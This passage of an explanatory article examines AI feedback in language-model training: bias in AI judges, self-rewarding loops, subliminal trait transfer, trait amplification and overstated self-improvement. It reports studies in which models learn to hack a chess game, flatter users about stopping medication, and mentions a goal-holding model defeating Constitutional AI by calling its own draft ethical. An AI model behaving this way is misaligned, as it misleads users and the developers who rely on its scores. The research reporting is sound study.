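The best counter-evidence comes from an experiment by Lee and colleagues, in which the policy improved even though the judge was the same model as the starting policy. A stronger teacher therefore can't be the whole explanation. *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024) also reports benchmark gains with a modest judge, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. That judge first writes its own answer to the prompt, then uses it as a reference when criticising the others. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) trains a weak model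 on human-labelled data, uses it to label a larger set, and argues that the most capable models don't always give much better feedback.

None of this shows that training on AI labels works better than imitating a better model when one is available. Small developers should probably test imitation first, if the better model's licence allows it. Leading developers often have no better model to imitate, so the objection matters less for them.

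### Noise and bias

A short calculation makes Lambert's rule, that human labels are noisy with little bias and AI labels are biased with little noise, more precise. Suppose a developer wants to estimate how often people prefer warm answers to blunt ones, and the true figure is 60%. The usual measure of an estimate's error is

mean squared error = bias² + variance / n

where n is the number of labels. The bias is the error that would remain with unlimited labels. The variance measures how much single labels scatter, and for a choice between two options it is p × (1 − p), here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The square root of the mean squared error gives the typical size of the error.

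With 400 unbiased human labels, the typical error is

√(0.24 / 400) = 0.024

or 2.4 percentage points. Now suppose the AI judge chooses the warm answer 66% of the time, a bias of six points. With 40,000 AI labels, the variance term almost disappears, but the typical error is still 6.0 points. A million more labels wouldn't reduce it noticeably.

The human estimate is equally inaccurate when 0.24 / n equals 0.06², which happens at about 67 labels. With fewer than that, the AI labels give the better estimate. The break-even point depends heavily on the bias:

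| Bias of the AI judge | Human labels that give the same typical error |
|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 2,400 |
| 3 percentage points | 267 |
| 6 percentage points | 67 |
| 12 percentage points | 17 |

For this one question, human labels are the better buy, since 67 of them at $1 each cost $67, while 40,000 AI labels at the Reddit price cost about $180. But a reward model has to learn about thousands of kinds of answer. If a developer spread 100,000 human labels evenly over 10,000 unrelated questions, each question would get ten labels, and the typical error would be about 15 points. An AI judge with a six-point bias would be much more accurate. Real questions overlap, so a reward model can learn about one from labels for another, but the calculation helps explain how a biased judge can still train a good policy.

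Simply pooling human and AI labels may not help. If the developer adds the 400 human labels to the 40,000 AI labels, the AI labels make up 99% of the total and the error only falls to 5.9 points. In the mixed experiment by Lee and colleagues, human labels were already plentiful, so there was little noise left for AI labels to remove, and they could still add bias.

Reinforcement learning can make a bias more harmful than this estimate suggests. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) writes an AI judge's score as

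AI score = true quality + δ

where δ is a consistent error, such as a bonus for long or confident answers. If a short answer has a true quality of 2.0 and a padded one 1.8, but the judge gives the padded answer a bonus of 0.5, its score of 2.3 beats the short answer's 2.0. The policy then learns to pad its answers even though their quality falls.

Human labels also have a bias δ, and a judge's verdicts contain some noise, so Lambert's rule describes a difference of degree. The 67 labels in the example would be less useful if the raters shared a bias.

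### What laboratories do now

No public test seems to have repeated the comparison by Lee and colleagues with current models, or extended it to long documents, code or agents. Lambert writes in the September 2026 edition of his textbook that no studies have focused on the balance between human and AI feedback across broader domains. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a book-length overview, still cites the 2023 version of the comparison as evidence that AI feedback can be competitive in some settings.

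More recent studies test an easier question, whether AI feedback improves a model. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a model before and after reinforcement learning. The majority vote of four AI judges favoured the trained version on 63.3% of prompts and the original on 13.3%. The majority vote of human evaluators favoured the trained version on 50.7% and the original on 8.7%, with far more ties. The human results support the claim that the model improved, but the evaluators were non-experts, the test was small, and it included no version trained on human labels.

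Public information about what companies do is patchy, but it suggests that many combine human and AI feedback. According to Lambert, NVIDIA has trained several of its Nemotron models on a mix of human preferences bought from Scale AI and feedback from language models. Anthropic still uses Constitutional AI and has updated Claude's constitution. OpenAI has trained reasoning models such as o1 with a related method, deliberative alignment, which uses written safety policies. These descriptions give little detail about how many labels come from people or how the companies chose the mix.

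Rubrics have extended AI feedback to tasks that have no single correct answer but have checkable parts. Lambert gives the example of a museum curator who asks for five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. The rubric requires exactly five, each from a different culture and period, and includes looser criteria such as clear and engaging language.

A rubric can also give each criterion a weight. Suppose an answer to a science question states an essential fact worth 5 points, leaves out a reasoning step worth 3, includes a useful example worth 1 and makes a common mistake worth −1. It earns 5 of a possible 9 points, and one simple reward would be 5/9, or 0.56. Lambert considers training with rubrics an established way to improve skills such as scientific reasoning and factual accuracy. A language model often both writes the rubric for each prompt and grades the answers, so its errors about what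 makes a good answer can affect both the rubric and the grades.

AI feedback can also be advice. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, had a model check its Composer 2.5 model's attempts at programming tasks against a list of common bugs. When the reviewer found a bug, it inserted a hint into the text. Cursor then trained Composer to behave without the hint as it would have with it, and also used other rewards, such as whether the code was correct.

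Some companies have built models just for judging, but Lambert finds few of them in published training recipes. Leading general models already get extensive training in judging, and he thinks a developer needs a specialized judge mainly for tasks that depend on private information.

Lambert advises newcomers to try AI feedback first and expects larger operations to add human labels eventually. He cites research in which the best results on a broader set of tests, including some reasoning tasks, came from sending the hard comparisons to people and most of the rest to an AI judge.

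## How a model's judgements reach its successor and come back

When Lee and colleagues used one model as both the judge and the starting policy, people preferred the trained version 66% of the time. The judge knew nothing that the policy didn't, so it isn't obvious where the improvement came from. Scott Alexander raised the same puzzle about Anthropic's experiment in a 2023 blog post, *Constitutional AI: RLHF On Steroids*. He wrote that the experiment felt like "creepy perpetual motion", because Anthropic seemed to be teaching a model ethics by having it write an ethics textbook and then read it.

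### What a model can learn from itself

Alexander answers that a model has learned more about ethics than its behaviour shows. GPT-4 could write a decent essay on why racism is bad and still give a racist answer to another question, because a model doesn't automatically act on what it has learned about what people want. Constitutional AI has the model apply that knowledge in critiques or verdicts, then trains its behaviour on them. Alexander, a psychiatrist, compares this to cognitive behavioural therapy, in which a patient who thinks "everyone hates me" learns to check the thought against what he knows.

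If that is right, self-judging can close the gap between what a model knows and how it behaves, but it can add little after that, and it can't correct knowledge that was wrong to begin with. Alexander adds that the training covers only some situations, so the model may behave differently in others. A model that already had a goal to protect could also defeat the method by replying that its draft was ethical enough. He thought this was less of a risk with the models of 2023, which he considered more or less goalless.

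Another argument is that judging an answer can take much less skill than writing one. You can check a proposed factorisation by multiplying, for instance, without knowing how to find the factors. Suppose a policy solves a certain kind of problem 30% of the time. If it makes eight independent attempts, at least one is right with probability 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%. A judge that always spotted a correct attempt could therefore supply a correct example for nearly every problem, and the policy could learn from those examples.

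This argument fails where checking an answer requires solving the problem again. The GPT-3.5 judge in *HRLAIF* performed close to chance on multiple-choice questions, partly because it couldn't solve them itself. The argument also fails when the model that writes the answer and the model that judges it share an error. For example, a model that has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia will answer "Sydney" and then mark that answer correct.

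Repeated self-training can make a model's mistakes worse. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove that it can succeed even from a poor start, but their definition of success doesn't depend on whether the answers are correct. An answer's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model itself gives it, and a round of training fails if the model ends up giving its own most probable answer a probability of 50% or less.

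Asked for Australia's capital, the model might answer "Sydney" 53% of the time and "Canberra" 47%, which is odds of 8 to 7. With a drift penalty of β = 1, the ideal update squares the odds, to 64 to 49. After five such updates, the model answers "Sydney" about 99% of the time, which counts as a success under the theory. The same process helps when a model's most frequent answer is usually right. Fu and colleagues cite experiments on reasoning tasks in which this kind of reward beat trained reward models.

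### How an error gets back to the judge

A model's judgements reach its successor most directly through preference labels, as with the judge that overrated warm answers. Model-written answers can pass on more than a label's single choice, because each contains hundreds of words, along with the writer's facts, phrasing and mistakes. In the first stage of Constitutional AI, the assistant's own rewrites became training data. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) cites research in which training on model-written text reduced the variety of words, sentence structures and meanings from one generation to the next.

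An error can also return through the judge's parameters, because a reward model that starts as a copy of the policy has the same tendencies at first. *One Bias After Another* (2026) warns that a reward model biased towards the style of its own base model may give inflated scores to a policy from that base, whatever the quality of the answers. This bias depends on the prompt and is entangled with the content, so a developer can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

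Evaluation doesn't change a model's parameters, but developers use it to choose which model to keep. If a developer trains five versions and keeps the one its judge scores highest, the judge's preferences shape the next generation even if people supplied every training label. In their work on preference leakage, Li and colleagues list three ways a judge can be related to the model that produced the training data: they may be the same model, one may descend from the other, or they may belong to the same family. The judges' bias was strongest with the smallest student models and on subjective questions, where developers depend most on preference judgements.

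Some researchers want to automate evaluation as well. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, argue that human evaluation can't keep up with a system's growth, and propose a loop in which the model collects and selects its data, trains on it and has its progress assessed automatically. Their definition allows outside verifiers and teacher models, so the loop doesn't have to rely only on the model's own evaluations. If it does, the model's judgements can reach its successor by every route at once.

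Using human raters doesn't always keep a model's judgements out of its successor's training data. Some raters paste in a chatbot's verdict, and others may absorb its opinions. In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) describe hiring experiments in which people working with a moderately biased AI system copied its racial preferences almost exactly. Participants resisted only when the bias was extreme. Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that such decisions enter the text and feedback used to train the next model, so that biases compound. Their article is a commentary, and the hiring experiments cover only the step from model to person. It is plausible that the bias then reaches the next model, but the experiments don't show how much of it would.

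### Traits that pass through unrelated data

An error can pass from one model to another through training data in which it isn't visible. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they named subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to that trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experimental design. The researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. The teacher then continues lists of three-digit numbers, and the researchers discard any list that contains anything except numbers and separators. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists without the instruction about cats. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning.

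Training on numbers might itself have caused the change, so the design includes a control. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) notes that the unmodified model answers the same prompts to produce a dataset without the trait. The effect has also appeared when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers.

The teacher and student generally need a common origin for a trait to pass between them. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, note that in Cloud and colleagues' tests a preference for owls passed between copies of one base model but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. Instructing the teacher to love owls pushes its internal activity in roughly one direction, which also makes it slightly more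 likely to produce certain numbers. A student trained on those numbers learns the same push, and if it shares the teacher's base model, the push makes it favour owls too. Another model represents concepts differently, so training it on the same numbers doesn't give it the preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites a finding that most of the transfer depends on rare positions in the text where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens.

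The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a method that leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. With one size of add-on, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9% before training, when training and testing used the same standard opening instruction. When they removed the instruction for the test, the figure was only 12.9%. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters, and Blank and colleagues also saw it only with small add-ons.

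Within those limits, traits more serious than a fondness for animals can pass from teacher to student. Dubiński and colleagues made a teacher model cheat in a chess environment, then trained students on its number lists. The students tried to hack the game in 58.3% of episodes, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model. They learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which contain more information than the finished text. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student may pick up a related trait instead of the teacher's, so testing only for the original trait can miss the transfer.

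AI feedback usually passes on labels or scores instead of the judge's writing. To reproduce this, *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) had an unbiased student write five number lists per prompt. The judge was another copy of the same model, instructed to love a particular animal. For each prompt, the researchers chose the list whose probability rose most under that instruction as the winner, and the list whose probability rose least as the loser. They trained one student on these labels with DPO and another on the same labels reversed.

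If the labels pass on the judge's preference for an animal, the student with the normal labels should favour that animal more than the other student does. It did so on 96% of questions for lions and 82% for cats, but only 52% for pandas. When the judge gave its verdict in text, as judges normally do, the figures fell to 12%, 0% and 34%, so the preference no longer shifted in the expected direction. Judges that had been trained to have a bias gave mixed results.

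Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, tested a judge that scored each of the student's answers during reinforcement learning by the probability it assigned to that answer. They established transfer in 17 of 48 combinations of model, animals and method. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 7%, and the students had only one to two billion parameters. The animal a student named changed in just two combinations, which could be chance. They detected no transfer with judges built on other models.

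They also tried judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers. By the end of training, the student's preference had shifted in six of twelve combinations, towards the judge's in four and away from it in two.

The self-reinforcing loop usually meets the common-origin condition, because a policy and its judge are often trained from the same pretrained model. But if the judge gives written verdicts on ordinary prompts, a visible bias towards long or warm answers is probably the bigger danger for the developer, because the labels can pass it on even when the two models don't share an origin.

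### When a bias grows and when it settles

A simple model shows how an inherited bias could develop. It is an illustration with invented numbers:

next bias = g × present bias + s

Here g is the factor by which each generation multiplies the bias it inherits, and s is the error it adds. Starting from no bias, with s = 1 and g = 0.5, the bias goes 1, 1.5, 1.75 and approaches 2, which is s / (1 − g). With g = 1.2, it goes 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 and keeps growing.

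Values of g above 1 are possible because training can exaggerate a slight preference. Suppose the judge picks the warm answer over the blunt one 55% of the time, which gives a score gap of 0.2. If the policy starts out equally likely to write either, and β is 0.1, full optimisation multiplies the odds of the warm answer by e^(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. The policy then writes the warm answer 88% of the time. But the judging bias grows in the next round only if this policy, acting as judge, picks warm answers more than 55% of the time. If it picks them 52% of the time, the bias is shrinking even though the policy writes warm answers more often than before.

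The new errors may also be in the same direction each time. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) treats self-training as a chain of learners, each of which shifts the material towards its own built-in tendencies, such as a preference for frequent and simple patterns. Successive models of similar design would share those tendencies.

Now let unbiased human labels make up a share h of the training data. They scale down the whole expression:

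next bias = (1 − h) × (g × present bias + s)

Unlimited growth stops when (1 − h) × g falls below 1, which happens when h exceeds 1 − 1/g. For g = 1.2, the threshold is about 17%.

| | Generation 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0.5, no human labels | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.88 | 2 |
| g = 1.2, no human labels | 1 | 2.2 | 3.64 | 5.37 | No limit |
| g = 1.2, 20% human labels | 0.8 | 1.57 | 2.31 | 3.01 | 20 |
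| g = 1.2, 50% human labels | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.98 | 1.09 | 1.25 |

The loop can still be unsafe above the threshold. With 20% human labels, the bias settles only after dozens of generations, at twenty times the error that one generation adds. A developer watching the first four generations would see steady growth and couldn't easily tell it from growth without limit. The threshold also applies only if the human labels really come from humans. If a developer buys human labels for 18% of the data and a tenth of those secretly come from a model with the judge's bias, the true human share is 16.2%, which is below the threshold, and the bias again grows without limit.

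The linear form is a simplification. A real bias can't grow forever, since a policy can't write warm answers more than 100% of the time. The factor g may change as the bias grows, for example if the judge starts to score extreme answers lower. Biases can also interact, so that favouring warm answers makes answers longer too. Human raters have their own biases, and supplying 20% of the labels may not give them 20% of the influence, especially if they label only one kind of prompt. Developers also intervene when they notice a problem. The linear form still helps separate inherited bias from new error. Better instructions for the judge may reduce s, but if g stays above 1, even a small s eventually produces a large bias.

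### Why the winning answer looks better than it is

A judge can exaggerate progress even without a consistent bias, because the answer it picks is partly lucky. Suppose the true quality of a policy's answers varies with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge's error varies independently by the same amount. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The best of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's score is

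1.77 × 1.41 = 2.5

above average, measured in standard deviations of true quality. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average they contribute equally to the winner's lead. Only about 1.25 of it is real. A perfect judge would have found an answer 1.77 above average.

A second judge with independent errors would score the winners at about 1.25 on average, showing that the original judge's 2.5 was too high. If the error comes from a consistent preference, the original judge would give 2.5 again. Such a preference also does more harm in training than random errors, which largely cancel out.

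As the policy's answers become more alike, a smaller share of the winning answer's apparent lead over the average is real. If the standard deviation of true quality falls from 1 to 0.5 while the judge's error stays at 1, the top-scoring answer of 16 still appears about 1.97 above average, but only a fifth of that, or 0.39, is real. The apparent lead has dropped by about a fifth and the real one by more than two thirds. A loop can therefore keep producing winners that score far above average well after the policy has stopped learning much from them.

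### Four outcomes that can earn the same score

Repeated rounds can end in four ways, and a rising score from the loop's own judge is compatible with all of them.

| Outcome | The answers | Score from the loop's own judge |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement | Get better | Rises |
| Stable error | Keep a fault at about the same level | Rises, then levels off |
| Amplification | Show more of the fault in each generation | Rises, if the judge likes the fault |
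| Collapse | Shrink to a few repeated phrases | Can rise or stay high |

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, give an extreme example of the last row. They gave models a trait, such as superstitious optimism, and trained each new model on its predecessor's answers. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 1 to 100 for the trait and, separately, for coherence. In one run the optimism score came close to the maximum, although the answers were mostly strings of lucky emojis. That score measured only the trait, but a developer who wanted upbeat answers and looked only at it would have thought the training was going very well.

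The coherence score fell sharply in that run, so asking the same judge a second question exposed the collapse. The coherence score was less helpful when the researchers trained models on preference pairs. In one such run, it fell only a little while the average sentence became very short. Perplexity, a standard automatic measure of how hard a text is to predict, can also mislead. It can look good when a model repeats itself, because repetition is easy to predict. Roe and colleagues therefore also calculated it on short slices of text, where a model can't use the earlier repetitions to guess what comes next.

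Amplification is harder to spot than collapse, because the answers still read well. A fault that the judge rewards won't show up as a low score, and replacing the judge in each generation also changes the scale. Suppose the old judge prefers the new model to its predecessor in 60% of comparisons, and the new model, acting as judge, prefers its own answers in 75%. The extra 15 points could mean that the new judge detects quality the old one missed, or that it has a stronger form of the same bias. Going back to the old judge can't show which is true, because the new model learned from that judge's labels.

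## What experiments and one production case show about repeated rounds

The best-known test of the loop used one model to write answers, score them and then train on the results. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, a pretrained model from Meta, on 3,200 human-written requests and answers, plus 1,630 examples of how to score an answer. A model had generated the scoring examples, but the researchers kept only those whose scores matched a human ranking, so people's opinions shaped how the model first scored answers.

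From then on, the model judged its own answers. For each new prompt, it wrote four answers and scored them from 0 to 5, with a point for each of five criteria such as relevance and clarity. The researchers paired the highest-scoring answer, as the preferred one, with the lowest-scoring. They trained the next model with DPO on 3,964 such pairs, and that model wrote and judged the answers for the 6,942 pairs used to train its successor. There were therefore only two rounds of training on the model's own judgments. The paper counts three iterations because it includes the initial training on human data.

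| Model | Judge of its training pairs | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | None (human data) | 9.9% | 78.7% |
| Second | First model | 15.4% | 80.4% |
| Third | Second model | 20.4% | 81.7% |

The last column, which is the most relevant to the loop, shows that the model became a slightly better judge, although the new training pairs contained no examples of judging. Yuan and colleagues suggest that it had become better at following instructions in general, including the instructions for scoring.

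The win rates are harder to interpret. GPT-4 picked the winners, and the average answer grew to 2.3 times its original length over the two self-judged rounds. A blind comparison by people agreed overall with GPT-4, but it covered only 50 prompts and the researchers were the judges. Accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 57.5% to 53.1% on a set of science questions. The researchers concluded that the training mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows, which fits Alexander's explanation of Constitutional AI. They called their results preliminary and expected the improvement to level off.

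### A fall in the third round

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, went one round further with a different kind of self-judging. DPO ties an answer's score to how much training has raised its probability, so a model trained with DPO can be used to score answers without being prompted to judge them.

The researchers started with two models already trained with DPO, Zephyr 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B. In each round, the model wrote 16 answers per prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a training pair. For comparison, the researchers had the same models score their own answers in writing, much as Yuan and colleagues had done. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, corrected for length.

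| Model and type of self-judging | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, probabilities | 12.7% | 19.0% | 20.7% | 14.0% |
| Zephyr, written scores | 12.7% | 15.4% | 14.1% | 14.0% |
| Llama 3, probabilities | 18.2% | 25.1% | 27.6% | 20.6% |
| Llama 3, written scores | 18.2% | 20.3% | 21.8% | 16.9% |

With 805 test prompts, a win rate near 20% has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the drops of almost seven points are probably real. Llama 3 with written scores ended below where it started.

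The experiment doesn't establish that the judge caused the problem. Chen and colleagues suspect the cause was using the same prompts in every round, and one of their controls makes this more plausible. When they continued DPO on the original preference pairs, with no self-judging, Zephyr's win rate fell from 13.4% after one round to 5.0% after two, though Llama 3 was unharmed. Repeated training on the same material can evidently damage a model regardless of who labelled it. The researchers compared the self-judge's choices with GPT-4o's only in the first round, where they matched on about 70% of pairs, so it isn't known whether the self-judge got worse later.

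One round of training was enough for Zephyr to learn the judge's bias toward long answers. In that round, the winning answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losing ones. After training on those pairs alone, the model's answers averaged 2,570 characters, and its length-corrected win rate was 13.3%, barely better than at the start. A length penalty, set so that winning and losing answers were about equally long, raised that win rate to 18.9%. Without the penalty, the next round would have started from a model that already wrote long answers.

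### Winners and losers that grow alike

A loop could also slow down because the winning and losing answers it trains on become too similar in quality for the model to learn much from comparing them. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran ordinary self-rewarding on Llama 3.1 8B for four rounds and had GPT-4o-mini score the winners and losers. The gap between their scores shrank ninefold. Both came from the same improving model, so the losers improved along with the winners.

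This matters because of how DPO learns from a pair. The size and direction of each update are

update = β × (1 − P) × (change that favours the winner − change that favours the loser)

where P is the probability that the model's current scores give to the winner. If the two answers are close paraphrases, almost the same change to the parameters would make either one more likely. The two changes cancel and the model learns very little from the pair. Wang and colleagues prove that the difference in brackets can be no larger than a constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of the two answers. As that distance goes to zero, training stops.

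Wang and colleagues' experiment showed shrinking contrasts and smaller gains, but the complete stall is a prediction. Their model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, the same set of test prompts that Chen and colleagues used, rose from 6.0% before self-rewarding to 11.0%, 15.7%, 17.1% and 19.7% over the four rounds. Its results on two other tests slipped a little in the last round, by amounts that could be chance. Wang and colleagues used new prompts in each round and saw no fall like the one in the earlier study. That fits Chen and colleagues' suspicion about reused prompts, though the two studies also started from different models.

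The proposed remedy takes winners and losers from different versions of the model. The initial model's answers serve as losers whenever they score lower than the current model's, and a temporary, further-trained model supplies better winners. This reached a win rate of 29.4% in two rounds, using about as much computation as four ordinary rounds. Wang and colleagues also tried replacing the self-judge with separate judge models. One with 6 billion parameters did about as well as self-judging, and one with 13 billion did clearly better, so a developer who has a better judge available has no reason to prefer the model's own judgments.

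### Theoretical guarantees and their assumptions

The 2026 proof by Fu and colleagues that self-rewarding can work sounds more optimistic than these experiments. It has two parts. The first concerns a single round, and shows that in some hard cases the failure rate can't fall below roughly

√(κ × log M / n)

Here n is the number of training samples and M is the number of different models that training could produce. The important quantity is κ, the average over prompts of 1 divided by the probability that the model gives to its favourite answer. If that probability is 10% on every prompt, κ is 10.

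For long answers, κ can be very large. If an answer has 100 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of at most 90%, the whole answer has a probability of at most 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. κ is then at least about 38,000, and one round would need tens of thousands of samples to be reliable. More encouragingly, the second part of the proof shows that the influence of the starting model shrinks exponentially over repeated rounds, and the remaining error falls in proportion to 1/√n.

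The proof assumes that training can reach the best model under its objective. It also assumes that, on every prompt and in every round, the model's confidence in its top answer stays above a fixed minimum and exceeds its confidence in any other answer by at least a fixed margin. The token example shows how small that minimum might have to be for open-ended prompts, which often have many good answers and no clear best one.

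More importantly, the guarantee is about confidence, not correctness, as with the model that settled on Sydney. A falling win rate like the one in Chen and colleagues' third round therefore doesn't contradict the guarantee.

### One trait over many generations

Win rates combine everything a judge likes about an answer, so they are a poor way to tell whether one particular fault is growing. In an experiment published in May 2026, Roe and colleagues tracked seven traits separately: mystical bliss, superstitious optimism, hopelessness, sycophancy, contempt for humanity, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, and a form of misalignment that mostly meant reckless advice, such as investing a whole bonus in one start-up.

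A small seed dataset gave the first model its trait, and each later model learned from its predecessor's output. The researchers counted a run as amplification if, in the fourth cycle or later, GPT-4o-mini's trait score on 12 test prompts was at least 15 points higher than for the first seeded model. Traits that started above 85 could not meet this threshold because the scale ends at 100.

They used three methods of training and varied whether each cycle started again from the initial model or continued from the last one.

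| Training method | Each cycle starts from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating chat answers | Initial model | Traits mostly persisted or faded |
| Imitating documents | Initial model | Amplification in 12 of 270 trials |
| Imitating documents | Previous model | No significant amplification |
| DPO | Previous model | Reliable amplification of two traits, weaker for two others |
| DPO | Initial model | Amplification mostly absent |

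Imitation rarely strengthened a trait, and when it did, a tiny change in the setup could reverse the result. Superstitious optimism grew with 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 answers per cycle, but with 26 seed examples it had almost vanished by the sixth cycle. With larger datasets, a trait persisted without getting stronger, in some runs for at least 20 cycles. This is the "stable error" outcome, which a developer may also dislike because the fault remains.

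The document experiments covered only three of the seven traits. Of the 12 cases of amplification (4% of trials), five were for bliss, five for pessimism about Nvidia and two for misalignment.

The researchers repeated some of the chat runs in which a trait had grown. When they kept the first seeded model and changed only the later random choices, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 repeats. When they retrained the seeded model as well, it grew in one of 170. Neither figure is a good estimate of the general risk. The 43 repeats come from settings the researchers picked because the trait had already grown there once. The figure of one in 170 is too low because many of the retrained models never acquired the trait properly. For hopelessness, two extra seed examples could turn a faint trait into a strong one.

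When a trait grew, it usually damaged the answers so badly that any reader would notice, as with the strings of lucky emojis. Sycophancy was a partial exception. In some runs the models repeated stock phrases of praise, but they still wrote fluently while praising plans to stop taking medication or to replace surgery with essential oils.

### Why continual DPO is different

Roe and colleagues ran the DPO experiments on a small model, Qwen3 4B, with four of the traits. After the first cycle, the preferred answer in each pair came from the newest model and the rejected answer from the initial one. When each cycle continued training the previous cycle's model, superstitious optimism grew in every run with at least 80 pairs per cycle. Bliss also grew strongly, contempt for humanity grew moderately, and misalignment hardly grew at all.

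When each cycle restarted from the initial model, the trait grew only with a large dataset and a constant learning rate, and even then it stopped growing after the second cycle.

An example with invented numbers shows why the starting point matters. Suppose that 10% of the initial model's answers show a trait and one round of DPO triples the odds of that trait.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
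|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue from the previous model | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Restart from the initial model | 10% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The same push has a cumulative effect in the first row and a one-off effect in the second. In practice the push would vary from round to round, but the pattern matches the experiment.

Continuing from the previous model isn't enough by itself to amplify a trait. It produced no significant amplification with documents, and in the chat runs hopelessness grew about as often when training continued as when it restarted. Roe and colleagues argue that imitation makes an imperfect copy of a fixed target, whereas DPO pushes the model towards its predecessor's answers and away from the initial model's. The trait grows when that push repeats from an already shifted starting point.

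Continual DPO was also the only method that often strengthened a trait while leaving the answers mostly coherent, though short, so a developer could release such a model without noticing anything wrong.

This experiment had no judge, though. Its rule that the newest model's answer always wins represents users who always prefer the latest version. An AI judge might behave that way if it favours models trained on its own output, as some did in the tests of preference leakage. But it might also reject strange advice, such as telling an overworked user to follow a golden thread to good fortune. The experiment shows that training can turn a constant preference into a growing trait, but not that an AI judge would have that preference. The traits were artificial, the datasets were small, and an AI model produced the scores by answering the same question each time.

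The result also raises a concern about the remedy that Wang and colleagues proposed. Their method often pairs a new winner with a loser from the initial model, much like the arrangement that made traits grow here. They still use a judge's scores to choose the winner, so if the judge scored a fault highly, the contrast that keeps the model learning might also keep strengthening that fault. Their tests measured overall performance and wouldn't have shown this effect.

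### Loops that overstate their own progress

A loop can mislead its developer even when no trait is growing. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, October 2026) examined loops in which a model rewrites its own instructions. In each generation, the model proposed four new versions. The loop tested them on a set of questions and kept the best one if it beat the current version. The researchers also tested the result on 600 questions that the loop never used.

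Most rewrites after the first made the instructions worse. Only 4% to 39% were real improvements, depending on the model and task. But on a test of 16 questions, one lucky answer adds 6.25 percentage points, so a harmful rewrite could easily look like progress. The loop kept the rewrites that scored higher by luck and continued testing on the same 16 questions.

In the main experiment, which the researchers planned in writing beforehand, the final score on 16 questions was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on unused questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. On one task, sorting banking customers' requests, the average score on the 16 questions rose by 12.5 points, while real accuracy showed no clear change, ending 0.6 points lower than at the start.

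The loops also overstated their gains when the starting instructions were already good. The table shows averages over four such runs with Qwen3.5 4B.

| Task | Questions used for selection | Gain reported by the loop | Gain on unused questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying questions | 16 | 12.5 points | −2.2 points |
| Classifying questions | 256 | 5.4 points | 4.3 points |
| Banking requests | 16 | 14.1 points | 0.0 points |
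| Banking requests | 256 | 3.3 points | 1.8 points |

Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite didn't improve complete runs. But testing the first and current versions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias in reported gains and cut their typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still too large to confirm a small improvement.

These loops changed the model's instructions without training its parameters, and fixed rules marked the answers right or wrong. There was no biased judge, so the false progress came from luck and selection alone. AI feedback would add the judge's bias, which a larger test set wouldn't remove.

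### The goblins at OpenAI

Companies rarely explain how a fault developed over several versions of a released product. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) is an exception. It discusses the tendency of the company's models to keep mentioning goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their metaphors.

The company first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" in a few responses asked for the investigation to include the word. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't seem alarming at the time. Use of the words rose further with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that they were concentrated in one place.

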